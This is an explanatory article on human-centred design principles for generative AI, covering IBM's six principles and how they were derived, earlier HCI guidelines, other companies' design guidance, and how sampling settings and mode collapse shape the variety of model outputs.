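# Human-Centred Design Principles for Generative AI: Co-Creation, Transparency and Variable Outputs

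## Why generative AI needed its own design principles

Design principles for generative AI are general statements of what designers should provide for in software that produces text, images, music, code or other artifacts. They come from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computers and how to make that easier and safer. Most of this work is called "human-centred", meaning that design starts from what users need and struggle with, and only then considers what the technology can do. HCI researchers have published such advice for about forty years, first for terminals and later for windows and menus, websites, phones and AI. Since 2023, some have argued that generative AI needs its own list, and in 2024 a team at IBM published the most detailed one, with six principles. These researchers argue that generative AI differs from earlier software in both what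 the system produces and what the user enters.

### Generative and discriminative models

A discriminative model assigns an input to a class. A spam filter, for example, labels an email "spam" or "not spam". A generative model produces an artifact, such as a birthday poem a user requests from a chatbot.

In *Toward General Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, the forerunner of the 2024 IBM paper, Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2023) add that the two kinds of model differ in how consistent their outputs are. The makers of a spam filter expect it to give the same email the same label every time. A generative system can answer one request with several different artifacts, many of them valid, because the software picks its output partly at random. This is called *generative variability*, and the outputs can vary in quality as well as character. For example, the same request may produce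 two poems, only one of which keeps to its metre.

A user can read an email to check whether a spam filter labelled it correctly, but can't check a poem for correctness in the same way. Weisz and colleagues call an output "imperfect" either when it has a flaw, such as a missing carrot in an illustration meant to show a bunny with a carrot, or when it has no flaw but the user doesn't like it.

### Intent-based outcome specification

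The user's input has changed too. In *AI Is First New UI Paradigm in 60 Years*, Jakob Nielsen (2023) divided the history of computing into three ways of giving a computer work. In batch processing, from about 1945, users handed in a complete set of instructions, often as a deck of punched cards, and collected the result the next morning. A single mistake could ruin the whole run. From about 1964, users could give one command at a time, see what it did and adjust the next. Command lines, menus and buttons all work this way. In the third, which Nielsen called *intent-based outcome specification*, the user states the desired result and the system decides how to produce it.

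Nielsen's example was a pulp science-fiction magazine cover showing a cowboy in a space suit under two red moons on an airless world. Creating it in Photoshop in 2021 would have taken hundreds of commands. Bing Image Creator returned four pictures in a few seconds.

Nielsen called this a complete reversal of the locus of control, and saw from the start that users who don't know how the system made something would find it harder to correct. Users also have to describe what they want in prose, and Nielsen guessed from literacy research that half the population of rich countries cannot do this well enough to get good results. With commands, people hadn't needed to do this, because they could start with a vague goal and refine it as they went. Ravera and Gena (2025), in *On the usability of generative AI*, compare the written prompt to the tip of an iceberg, with the larger part of what the user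 wants still in their head or not yet formed.

Nielsen even doubted that the new style should be called "interaction", because user and computer no longer took turns. That was probably too strong. Nielsen disliked the space suits in the picture and remarked that another round with the AI might fix them. Another round is a form of turn-taking, though the tools of 2023 supported it badly. *Intent by Discovery*, a later Nielsen essay, explains more fully that the user has to supply the outcome, the constraints on it, and the limits of what the system may do on its own. For example, "Plan my Chicago trip" leaves out the budget, the meetings that cannot move and whether the system may buy the tickets.

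### Interface guidelines before 2023

By 1986 the standard collection of interface rules had about a thousand entries, and developers found it intimidating. Nielsen and Molich (1990), in *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces*, cut it to nine. The rules were to keep the dialogue simple, speak the user's language, limit what the user has to remember, be consistent, give feedback, mark exits clearly, provide shortcuts, write good error messages and prevent errors. They were used in heuristic evaluation, a cheap method in which a few people note where an interface breaks a rule, without testing it on users. In four experiments the average evaluator found between 20 and 51 per cent of the known problems, but pooling the findings of three to five evaluators worked rather well.

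Nielsen's list of usability heuristics began as a rubric for grading student exercises, and Nielsen admits in *How I Developed the 10 Usability Heuristics* that it was a matter of opinion. Nielsen (1994) gave it a firmer basis in *Enhancing the Explanatory Power of Usability Heuristics* by rating 101 heuristics from seven published lists on how well each explained 249 real usability problems. Consistency explained the most, at 23 per cent. The ratings were one person's judgement, but they give some idea of what is at stake when a whole class of software cannot easily be consistent. The list settled at ten heuristics, which Nielsen notes in *The 10 Usability Heuristics Reimagined* (2023) have not changed since 1994.

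All of this assumed software that does what the user tells it. When software guesses what the user wants, designers must also decide when it should act on the guess. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research addressed this problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). HCI researchers were then arguing over whether to build automated "agents" or better tools for direct control, and Horvitz wanted to combine the two. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program. LookOut used a text classifier, trained at first on about 1,000 messages, to estimate the probability that a user reading an email would want to schedule an appointment.

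Whether LookOut should step in depends on that probability, *p*, and on two possible losses: *a*, from an unwanted interruption, and *b*, from failing to help when the user wanted help. It should act when *p* × *b* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *a*, which means when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). As a hypothetical example, if *b* is three times as large as *a*, the software should act when *p* is above 25 per cent. LookOut could also ask the user whether to act. Horvitz's twelve principles build on this reasoning. He recommends that designers consider the user's attention before interrupting, make the service easy to call up and dismiss, have it do less when uncertain, and let the user refine the result.

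Twenty years later Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019), in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, boiled 168 recommendations down to 18. Eight of them correspond to principles of Horvitz's. The Microsoft-led team grouped them by the moment at which they matter:

- At first use, designers should make clear what the system can do and how well it can do it.
- During use, they should show information that fits the user's current task and respect social norms.
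- When the system is wrong, they should make it easy to dismiss or correct, and make clear why it did what it did.
- Over time, they should let it learn from the user but change its behaviour cautiously.

Forty-nine design practitioners then looked for each guideline in 20 popular products and reported 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where a product broke one. The products were shopping and music recommenders, route planners, step counters, email and news-feed filters, photo organisers, search engines, voice assistants and phone autocompletion. Nearly all of them rank, filter, recognise or recommend. Autocompletion, which produces a few words at a time, came closest to generation.

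Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, challenged a more basic assumption, that more automation means less human control. Engineers had built this into a ten-level scale, in use since 1978, that ran from a human who makes every decision to a computer that ignores the human. Shneiderman put control and automation on separate axes. A phone camera is high on both, because it sets focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the owner previews the picture, frames it and can touch the spot that should be sharp. An airbag needs high automation and little human control because a person has no time to intervene. A piano needs high control and little automation because people want to play it themselves. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman advised designers to aim for high levels of both, through interfaces that are "comprehensible, predictable,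 and controllable" and actions that are quick, incremental and reversible. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) still presents the separation of control from automation as Shneiderman's key insight.

### Where the older rules fit badly

In his consistency heuristic, Nielsen (1994) wrote that users should never need to ask whether "different words, situations, or actions mean the same thing". Designers commonly extend this to mean that the same command should always do the same thing. With generative AI, pressing "generate" twice on the same prompt gives two different results. In *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, Weisz, He and colleagues (2024) ask whether this breaks the heuristic, and whether an output the user didn't expect or like counts as an error. Amershi and colleagues had already found AI products inconsistent in 2019, but in their examples the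 language model had been updated, the user was different or the lighting in the room had changed. A generative model can produce different outputs without any such change.

Some of this conflict goes away on a closer reading, because Nielsen's sentence is about what actions mean. A "generate" button that always makes a new version keeps its meaning, as the shuffle button on a music player does. Designers can also keep everything around the output consistent. Ravera and Gena kept the familiar chat layout in their prototype so that users would recognise the buttons. The remaining difficulty is practical, because a user who wants an earlier picture back, or the same picture with one thing changed, may have no command that is sure to produce it. Shneiderman's camera shows the picture before the user presses the button, whereas an image generator usually shows it only afterwards.

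The guideline "Make clear what the system can do" is also hard to apply to generative AI. Designers can list what a step counter measures, but no one can write such a list for a general-purpose chatbot, because its developers did not plan all of its abilities and users find out what works by trying prompts. Weisz and colleagues expect designers to struggle with the guideline for this reason. Designers can show sample prompts, but users can't learn the limits of the chatbot's abilities from them.

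Google's guidebook for AI designers recommends "Design & evaluate the reward function", which is about weighing false positives against false negatives. In a spam filter, a false positive is a good email in the junk folder, and a false negative is spam in the inbox. Weisz and colleagues write that these measures have no meaning in generative uses, which seems right for a poem. Horvitz's calculation has the same limit. It can determine whether to offer a poem, since the user either wants one or doesn't, but not which poem to offer. Weisz and colleagues' claim is too broad for whole products, however. Many chatbots have a safety filter, which is a discriminative model, and a filter that blocks a harmless request produces an ordinary false positive.

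Weisz and colleagues also think the guideline "Make clear why the system did what it did" may matter less when the user simply wants a good artifact. Someone with a usable illustration may not care why the system produced it, whereas an applicant rejected by a bank needs to know the reason. But Nielsen's warning about correction counts against this view, because the reason becomes useful as soon as the illustration is wrong.

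None of this makes the older lists obsolete. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), a study of app-store reviews, treats Nielsen's ten heuristics as still very applicable, and Nielsen says they hold but need reinterpreting. For example, "visibility of system status" used to mean showing progress through steps the user had chosen, but now means showing how the system has interpreted the user's intent and what it is about to do. Keeping the heuristics but reinterpreting them is probably the most defensible position, and it leaves a narrower case for new principles than the IBM papers make. The clearest gap in the older lists concerns what a user does with five valid outputs.

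### Variability as a strength or a cost

Weisz and colleagues concede in the 2023 paper that generative systems inherently violate the rule of consistent response, but they call generative variability "a core strength". A user who gets several different images, or several versions of a program, can explore the possibilities and may learn about the field in the process. On this view, the designer's job is to help people use the variation and to tell them about it early, because users who expect one fixed answer will struggle.

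The opposing view is that unpredictability harms usability. Amershi and colleagues warn that inconsistent behaviour can confuse users, erode their confidence and lead them to abandon a product. Ravera and Gena list unpredictability among the common problems of generative AI, along with the difficulty of fine-tuning outputs. Shneiderman also demands predictable interfaces.

The two groups are partly discussing different kinds of variation. Amershi and colleagues had in mind variation that nobody asked for, such as a search engine that returns different results to different people. Weisz and colleagues are thinking of an artist who wants to see ten compositions. Much depends on the user's goal, and Weisz and colleagues distinguish *production*, where the user needs one satisfying artifact, from *exploration*, where the user wants to see a range of possibilities. A programmer who needs one working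 function gains little from variety itself, though extra attempts raise the odds that one of them works. The distinction doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the same person often uses the same tool for both.

### Control, legibility and variable output

Designers of generative systems therefore face three problems. The first is *control*. In intent-based outcome specification, users state only the result they want, so they need another way to steer the work and to change one part while keeping the rest. The second is *legibility*. Users need to understand the system and its outputs, including what the system can do, how it interpreted the request and whether a given output is good enough to use. The third is *variable output*, which the older guidelines covered least. Designers have to decide how many versions to show and how to help users compare them, and they have to make sure users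 can return to an earlier version they liked.

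## The six IBM principles and how they were derived

Weisz and colleagues respond to the problems of control, legibility and variable output with six principles, each with four strategies. A strategy is a concrete feature, or a step in the design process, that puts a principle into practice. For example, "Design for Generative Variability" is a principle, and showing users a history of their outputs is one strategy for following it. No principle or strategy is compulsory, and designers judge which principles apply to a product and which strategies suit it.

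Three of the principles address issues that designers knew from earlier AI systems: responsible design, trust, and users' mental models (their ideas of how a system works and what it will do). The other three address generative variability, co-creation and imperfection, issues that the IBM team considers unique to generative AI.

| Principle | Purpose | Strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Design responsibly | Solve real problems for users and limit harm | Use a human-centred approach; identify and resolve value tensions; expose or limit emergent behaviours; test and monitor for user harms |
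| Design for mental models | Show users how to work well with the system | Orient the user to generative variability; teach effective use; understand the user's mental model; teach the AI system about the user |
| Design for appropriate trust and reliance | Help users decide when to rely on an output | Calibrate trust using explanations; provide rationales for outputs; use friction to avoid overreliance; signify the role of the AI |
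| Design for generative variability | Help users handle several differing outputs | Leverage multiple outputs; visualize the user's journey; enable curation and annotation; draw attention to differences across outputs |
| Design for co-creation | Let users shape the outputs and work on them with the system | Help the user craft effective outcome specifications; provide generic input parameters; provide controls relevant to the use case and technology; support co-editing of outputs |
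| Design for imperfection | Help users understand and repair outputs that fall short | Make uncertainty visible; evaluate outputs using domain-specific metrics; offer ways to improve outputs; provide feedback mechanisms |

### The principles applied to a museum-label tool

Suppose a software company wants to sell museums a tool that drafts exhibit labels. A curator enters the catalogue record of a bronze jug, and the tool writes a sixty-word label for visitors.

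Responsible design starts before the tool exists. The designers would watch curators at work, and might find that they write labels quickly but wait weeks for colleagues to approve them. In that case, a drafting tool would solve the wrong problem. The designers would also look for value tensions, or conflicts between what different people want from the product. The museum's director may want labels sooner, the curator may care most about accuracy, and the community that made the jug may object to how earlier labels described the jug's arrival in the museum.

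The designers also have to decide how to handle emergent behaviours, which are abilities that nobody trained the model to have. The model behind the tool could perhaps estimate the jug's price or answer visitors' questions. An open chat box would expose such abilities, while a form with a few fixed fields would mostly block them. Weisz and colleagues similarly contrast ChatGPT, whose users can discover unplanned uses by typing, with the music generator AIVA, whose menus offer only selected functions. Before release, the designers would test the tool on difficult cases, such as objects that soldiers looted, and give staff a way to report harmful drafts.

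A curator who opens the tool for the first time would see two different drafts for one record, with a note that the next attempt will differ again. This teaches the curator about generative variability, which is part of designing for mental models. To check what curators believe about the tool, the designers could ask them where the date in a draft came from. If curators answer that the tool looked it up in the catalogue, when the model guessed it, the design has misled them. Weisz and colleagues expect users to acquire a picture of the model that helps them work with it, even if it isn't technically accurate. The tool could also store information about its users, such as the museum's house style and typical visitors.

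Co-creation affects how the curator states the request and revises the result. The tool could have separate fields for the audience, the length and the point to emphasise, instead of an empty text box. Generic controls would include the number of drafts and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices so that the curator can try to get the same draft again, while reading age would be a control specific to labels. The curator could also rewrite the opening sentence by hand and have the tool fit the rest of the label to it.

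To design for variability, the company might have the tool return three drafts, one about how a smith made the jug, one about its owner and one about the excavation. The tool would highlight facts that appear in only one draft, save earlier drafts with the requests that produced them, and let the curator attach notes such as "good opening, wrong century". The tool could also generate ten drafts and show the curator only the best, which still counts as leveraging multiple outputs.

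The curator has to decide whether to rely on the label before it goes to the printer. Under the trust principle, the tool would open with a notice that it condenses records well but is weak on attributions, link each claim to a catalogue entry, and mark the sentences that the AI wrote. It would also require the curator to confirm each date, which adds *friction*, a deliberate delay that prompts the user to think. Designing for imperfection means helping users find and fix flaws in the output. The tool could underline a date that the record does not contain, check the length and reading level, offer buttons for a shorter or simpler version, and collect curators' ratings for later training.

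One feature can serve several principles. Google Bard (now Gemini) showed several drafts of each answer, which Weisz and colleagues cite both as a way to teach users about variability and as a form of friction, because comparing drafts slows users down. Designers who use the principles as a checklist could therefore count the same feature twice.

### From seven principles to six

The team began by searching two scholarly databases and reading the proceedings of workshops on AI and creative work. It also looked for common design patterns in nine commercial products. Research papers mostly described what users need, such as explanations, while the products showed specific ways to meet a need, such as the list of abilities and limitations on ChatGPT's opening screen. The team based its two levels, principles and strategies, on this difference.

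Weisz and colleagues published the first version, with 7 principles and 22 strategies, in the 2023 paper. Six of the principles were to design *for* multiple outputs, imperfection, human control, exploration, mental models and explanations, and the seventh was to design *against* harms. The paper called the principles "in their infancy" and in need of validation in real-world settings.

The second round consisted of informal feedback. About 50 researchers attended the workshop where the team presented the principles, and over 1,000 design practitioners at IBM viewed them in an internal guide. The team then dropped explanations as a separate principle because it now saw them as one way to achieve appropriate trust. It also added "Design for Optimization", for users who want a single good artifact, alongside the existing "Design for Exploration". This version had 8 principles and 29 strategies.

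For the third round the team recruited 18 IBM design practitioners from outside its own ranks and gave them a modified heuristic evaluation, as Amershi and colleagues had done for their guidelines. Instead of using principles to find faults in a product, the evaluators used products to find faults in the principles. The nine products were the same ones the team had examined at the start:

- the chatbots ChatGPT and Google Bard
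- the image generators DALL-E, DreamStudio, Midjourney and Adobe Firefly Generative Fill
- the music generator AIVA
- the programming assistant GitHub Copilot
- IBM's own watsonx.ai Prompt Lab, a tool for testing prompts.

Two people separately evaluated each product for about an hour. For each principle, they first collected examples from the product while a cover hid the strategies, so that the team's list would not steer them. They then removed the cover and matched each example to a strategy, marked it "not sure" or proposed a new strategy. Finally, they rated how relevant and how clear the principle was. The team left out five strategies, the four under responsible design and the one on understanding users' mental models, because outsiders cannot see how a company designed its product.

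Evaluators used a strategy's label in a way the team had not intended in 16 cases, which led the team to rename two principles. Under "human control", evaluators kept listing controls that had nothing to do with generation, such as Photoshop's ordinary editing tools. The team renamed the principle "co-creation" to point to the work a person and a model do together. In the 2023 paper, co-creation had been only one strategy for coping with imperfect outputs.

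The new name is clearer about scope but, unlike "human control", doesn't indicate who has the final say. Weisz and colleagues had called keeping people in control a core tenet of human-centred AI. The final version includes this idea only in its description of co-editing, where the user "should retain agency and decision-making authority".

The team renamed the "multiple outputs" principle "generative variability" because many evaluators thought it was only about displaying several outputs at once. The team also meant it to cover how users organise outputs, track them over time and tell them apart.

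The evaluators found features that no strategy described, so the team added three strategies: teaching the AI system about the user, helping the user write effective specifications, and co-editing. Helping the user write specifications is a surprisingly late addition, since it addresses Nielsen's intent-based outcome specification more directly than any other strategy.

Some ideas from the 2023 paper are missing from the final 24 strategies, including the sandbox, a separate space where users can try out outputs without affecting their main work. The paper also had headings for deliberate misuse and for the replacement of human workers, but none of the strategies mentions either. A team resolving value tensions might well raise these issues without a prompt from the list, for example if a museum bought the label tool in order to dismiss its writers.

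### Optimization and exploration

In the largest change of the third round, Weisz and colleagues removed exploration and optimization from the list of principles and made them two goals that a user can have. *Optimization*, getting an artifact that meets certain criteria, replaces what the 2023 paper called production. The team chose the word because the first output may need refining before it is good enough. *Exploration* now covers both finding ideas and learning about a subject, which the 2023 paper counted as separate aims.

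The evaluators prompted this change as well. Five of them found that nearly all the strategies under the two principles overlapped with strategies elsewhere. One, faced with several versions of the same advice about multiple outputs, wrote: "Again?? I'm not copying my examples another time." The team also could not sort products by goal, because many support both. For example, in an earlier IBM study, software engineers who used a generative model to translate code between programming languages also improved their knowledge of programming.

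The goals still affect which principles matter most. A curator looking for an exhibition theme is exploring, and benefits most from generative variability. The same curator trying to perfect a sixty-word label is optimizing, and needs more help with imperfection, precise specifications and co-editing. Trust and reliance also matter more in optimization, especially in high-stakes work. But these are differences of degree. Several candidates can help a user who needs only one, and a draft that misses the point can suggest a new idea.

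This is a sensible correction, because a goal belongs to the user and not to the product. But it makes the designer's problem harder, since an interface that offers many varied drafts for exploration could get in the way of someone finishing a label. Weisz and colleagues rely on designers to know their users, and give no method for telling which goal a user has at a given moment.

### Evidence that the principles are relevant and useful

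The evaluators found 286 examples across the nine products, with at least one for every strategy evaluated and an average of 11.9 per strategy. That average implies 24 strategies, which are the 29 from the second round minus the five that the team left out. The final list also has 24 strategies, but it includes those five and three that the team added afterwards, so the examples bear on only about two-thirds of it.

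The many examples are weaker evidence of the principles' relevance to commercial products than Weisz and colleagues suggest, because the team had drawn on the same nine products when it wrote the first version. A principle based partly on what DALL-E and Copilot already do will naturally have examples in those products. An example also shows only that a company built a feature, not that the feature helps anyone. The evaluators' search for gaps is more informative because it could have counted against the principles, and in three cases it did.

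Relevance ratings were generally high, but lower for optimization, human control, and trust and reliance. Four of the ten people who evaluated image or music generators rated trust and reliance "not relevant" because they thought overreliance was less of a concern in creative work. The team accepted that relevance can vary with the use, but added examples of risks in creative outputs, including poor quality, bias and underrepresentation. This is a fair answer for many pictures, since someone who asks for images of doctors and accepts only white men without noticing has relied on the output too readily. It is less convincing for a melody, which the user can judge by listening.

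In the fourth round, two IBM product teams tried the principles on their own work in 90-minute online workshops. Four people from the Prompt Lab team assessed their existing product, and ten people planned a chatbot to support user research. The paper lists these 14 participants, but its discussion section gives the total as 12. Each workshop split into two groups, with each group taking three of the six principles.

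The Prompt Lab team produced 46 design ideas and the chatbot team 56. The ideas included new features, changes to the design process and questions to settle before making a decision. One participant suggested ready-made "effects" that would add wording to a prompt, such as the style of a famous author. Another suggested rewarding the best prompt writers and sharing their work. A researcher on the chatbot team said the session had revealed "crucial blind spots" that could endanger the product. Participants also wanted more examples of the principles in use, which an appendix now provides, and one thought that designers could not apply "Design for Imperfection" without doing user research first.

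After making final changes to the wording, the team asked the 18 evaluators from the third round to rate the clarity of the principles again, and 14 did. The average rose from 4.29 to 4.58 out of 5. The increase was statistically significant (*p* = .02) but small, and the first score left little room for improvement. The raters had also spent an hour with an earlier version, so some of the gain may have come from familiarity rather than better wording.

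The team introduced the principles to 10 IBM product groups, with support from design executives. In a separate hour-long session, 62 people used the principles to assess a recently released IBM product. They found 10 usability problems and suggested 6 new features. The product's designers added several of the recommendations to their plan for future versions, which is the closest the study comes to showing an effect on a real product.

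All this is good evidence that practitioners found the principles clear and could use them to think of things to build. It doesn't show that the principles work better than another list, or than 90 minutes of discussion without one, because the study had no comparison group. The team counted the ideas but did not measure their quality. Nobody tested whether users of the resulting products did better work, chose better outputs or caught more mistakes. All the evaluators and workshop participants worked at IBM, and both workshop teams were designing IBM products. The researchers at the 2023 workshop included outsiders, but their feedback was informal.

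Weisz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine experimental systems and that the principles do not help designers choose a model or decide when its performance is "good enough". The second limit is a serious gap for the label tool, because its designers would need to know how many wrong dates in a hundred labels a museum can tolerate.

### Imperfection and better models

Weisz and colleagues argue that "Design for Imperfection" would still apply to better models than those of 2023. Technical progress might eliminate flaws such as bugs in code or made-up facts, they say, but it would leave another kind of imperfection, a mismatch between what the user intends, how the prompt expresses it and what the model produces.

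The reply is right about part of the mismatch. A user may leave something out of the prompt, or the model may fail to do what the prompt says. Better models can fix the second problem, for example by keeping to a sixty-word limit, but they can't fully fix the first. If the curator hasn't decided whether the label is for children or adults, the prompt doesn't contain the answer. The model could ask, or guess from the museum's other labels. But some people find out what they want only when they see a draft they don't like, and they will still need to revise it.

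Better models would therefore change which strategies matter under this principle without making it obsolete. Warnings about uncertainty and checks against measurable criteria mostly address flaws, so they would matter less as flaws became rarer. Users would still need ways to edit, regenerate and choose among alternatives, because these also address mismatch.

### Guidance from Google, Microsoft and Apple

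Three other large companies publish advice for designers of generative products. Like IBM, they tell designers to keep users in control and to prepare for wrong outputs. The IBM team read Google's and Microsoft's guidelines during its literature review, so this agreement is not independent confirmation. The companies differ more in how they treat variable outputs and in how specific their advice is.

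Google PAIR's *People + AI Guidebook* (2019), from the company's People + AI Research team, is older than the current generation of chatbots. Google revised it in 2021 and again later, and Google's *People-centered AI*, a conference session on generative products, drew on the later update. Design Principles FTW's *Principles for AI design by PAIR* (2025), a copy of the Guidebook's principles on a site that collects such lists, has five:

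- give users a suitable level of autonomy
- align the AI with how people behave in the real world
- treat safety as a task that evolves
- adapt the system using feedback
- create AI that enhances work and play.

The first of these resembles co-creation, because it has designers consider which tasks users want to hand over and how much effort it takes to steer the system. None of the five covers systems that give different outputs for the same request.

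Google's more detailed advice is strongest on trust. *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of Google PAIR's Guidebook, advises designers to help users know when to trust the system and when to use their own judgement. Designers should explain more when more is at stake. A navigation app may not need to explain its arrival time for a daily commute, but it should tell someone driving to the airport that its traffic data refreshes only every hour. The chapter's main examples are apps that identify plants and recommend running routes, so a designer must work out how the advice applies to a poem or a picture. This is fairly easy for the label tool, because a label contains facts that a curator can check.

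Microsoft's *Creating a dynamic UX* is closer to the IBM framework. Its readers are developers who build "copilots", Microsoft's name for AI assistants inside other software. Its three principles are to keep the human in control, avoid making the copilot seem human, and consider everyone the product affects, not just its users. Much of its practical advice could serve as an IBM strategy. It advises designers to replace one large prompt with several fields, let users edit outputs, and cite sources with direct quotations. It also advises them to add friction when users save, share, copy or paste an output, and to make clear that users are taking ownership of it. Microsoft warns that citations alone will not stop a copilot from making things up.

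Microsoft gives firmer guidance than IBM on human-like design. Weisz and colleagues find no clear consensus on whether an AI system should have a human name or an avatar, and insist only that users know when they are dealing with AI. Microsoft advises against words such as "think" and "feel" in a copilot's responses, though it allows "I". It also prefers the button label "Summarize with copilot" to "Copilot, summarize", to remind users that they are in charge.

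Microsoft's guidance also goes further on when to withhold an output. Weisz and colleagues mention "I don't know" responses when the model's confidence is low. Microsoft would also withhold outputs that might be inappropriate, but it recommends prepared responses on subjects such as self-harm and elections so that the copilot does not simply end the conversation. Microsoft's *HAX Design Library* still uses the 18 guidelines of 2019, now illustrated with examples from Copilot in Word and PowerPoint, whereas IBM wrote a new list for generative AI.

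Apple's specific guidance on generative AI is the newest. *What’s new* (2026), a log of changes to Apple's design guidelines, records a new page on generative AI in June 2025. A year later Apple added advice on letting people refine results and on giving feedback during generation, and updated its advice on choosing a type of model. Apple's general principles are much broader. *Principles of great design* (2026), a talk for developers, covers eight, from purpose to delight, and discusses AI under responsibility. Its example is a recipe app whose user has recorded an allergy. The model may still suggest an ingredient that causes a severe reaction, so designers should consider previews, confirmations and disclaimers, or remove the feature if the danger outweighs its value. IBM's human-centred approach can also lead to the conclusion that a product should not use generative AI, but Apple is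 more direct about removing a feature.

Of the four companies, IBM puts the most emphasis on variation between outputs. Microsoft recommends a history of outputs because a new prompt may give a worse result than the last, and suggests that users may want to combine parts of several outputs. But its tips for output design do not include generating several alternatives at once. In the talk, Apple mentions unexpected outputs only as a danger to guard against. That is the right priority for a recipe that could cause an allergic reaction, but a curator looking for a fresh way to describe a jug may want an unexpected output.

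## Why a model's outputs vary, and why they often vary too little

The IBM principles assume that a generative system can offer several worthwhile alternatives. But a language model's answers to the same request often differ much more in wording than in ideas, and the usual randomness controls do little to change that.

### How a language model picks the next token

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. One different token near the start of a museum label, such as "smith" instead of "owner", changes the scores for every later token, so two drafts can differ greatly.

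*Temperature*, written *T*, controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where the sum runs over all the tokens. Suppose there are only three, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At *T* = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or about 67 per cent. A lower temperature makes it more dominant and a higher one less so:

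| Score | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one at random. *Top-k* sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. *Top-p* keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a set share, such as 90 per cent. *Min-p* keeps every token that is at least a set fraction as likely as the top one.

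Many image models instead start from a grid of random noise and remove it in steps until a picture that fits the prompt remains. Much of the variation comes from the starting noise, so changing that noise usually changes the composition.

In both cases the computer calculates its "random" numbers from the random seed, so reusing a seed repeats them. This reproduces an output only if everything else stays the same too, including the prompt, the settings and the model version. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services give varying answers even at a temperature of zero. A passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gives the main reason, which is that a server processes requests in batches whose size changes with demand. Computers round numbers as they add them, and a different batch size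 can change the order of the additions and so the rounding. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the text then changes too. A product that lets users go back to an earlier draft should therefore store the draft itself rather than rely on the prompt and seed to recreate it.

### Why several attempts help

Random variation is useful when a single attempt may fail. Suppose each attempt at writing a program works with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so at least one works with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, this probability is 83 per cent.

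Researchers who test code generators call this measure *pass@k*. It is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem passes its tests, averaged over many problems. To estimate it for one problem, they usually generate a larger number of programs, *n*, count the *c* programs that pass, and calculate the probability that a random selection of *k* programs includes at least one that passes. The estimate is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs from *n*.

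Making several attempts at a problem doesn't help if they all succeed or fail together. If a model always solves 30 per cent of problems and never solves the rest, its chance of solving a randomly chosen problem is 30 per cent, whether it makes one attempt or five.

Real models fall between these extremes. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 on school maths problems. The base model, trained only to predict text, was right 56 per cent of the time on one attempt. When it had 16 attempts, at least one was right for 94 to 97 per cent of problems. That figure would have been almost 100 per cent if each attempt had an independent 56 per cent chance of being right on every problem. A version with further training for reasoning was right 93 per cent of the time on one attempt and reached the same 94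 to 97 per cent range with 16. Retrying added about 40 percentage points for the first model and at most four for the second. The second model is therefore better for users who want one answer, but they have little reason to press "regenerate" when it fails.

Users also need a way to tell which attempt worked. For a program they can run tests, but a curator with five draft labels has to read all five.

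### Mode collapse

Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model concentrates on a few typical outputs although many others would be valid. Rios-Sialer (2026) notes in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that the term came from an earlier kind of image generator and that people now use it loosely for language models. *SimpleStrat*, which presents a method for getting more varied answers, gives the example of a model that plays rock, paper, scissors and picks rock 99 times in 100.

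The largest study of everyday requests is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests that people had made to a chatbot, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They report 25 of the models in detail. To compare answers, they converted each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79 per cent of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

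For comparison, answers picked at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This baseline exaggerates the result, since two answers about time will resemble each other more than an answer about time and one about phone cases. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the random pairs only give a sense of the scale. Metaphors about time from fifty people would have been a better baseline, but the study doesn't include any. The examples are more convincing. Most of the 1,250 metaphors from the 25 models were versions of "time is a river", with a smaller group around "time is a weaver". Two models from different companies both described a range of phone cases with the phrase "with bold, eye-catching".

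In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) looked at words and rhymes instead of meanings. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 subjects and had models write roughly 70,000 prompts, so that no single wording would shape the results. They collected 1,130,888 poems from 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40 per cent of its poems. The Ministral models opened 16.8 per cent of theirs with "in twilight's hush".

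Yet each model also produced between about 9,800 and 20,000 different pairs of rhyming words, most of them rarely. The most common 1 per cent of pairs made up 31 to 50 per cent of all uses, compared with 12 per cent in a collection of 1,442 published human poems. Matthews and Hamilton conclude that the models can write diverse poems but seldom do, and call this laziness.

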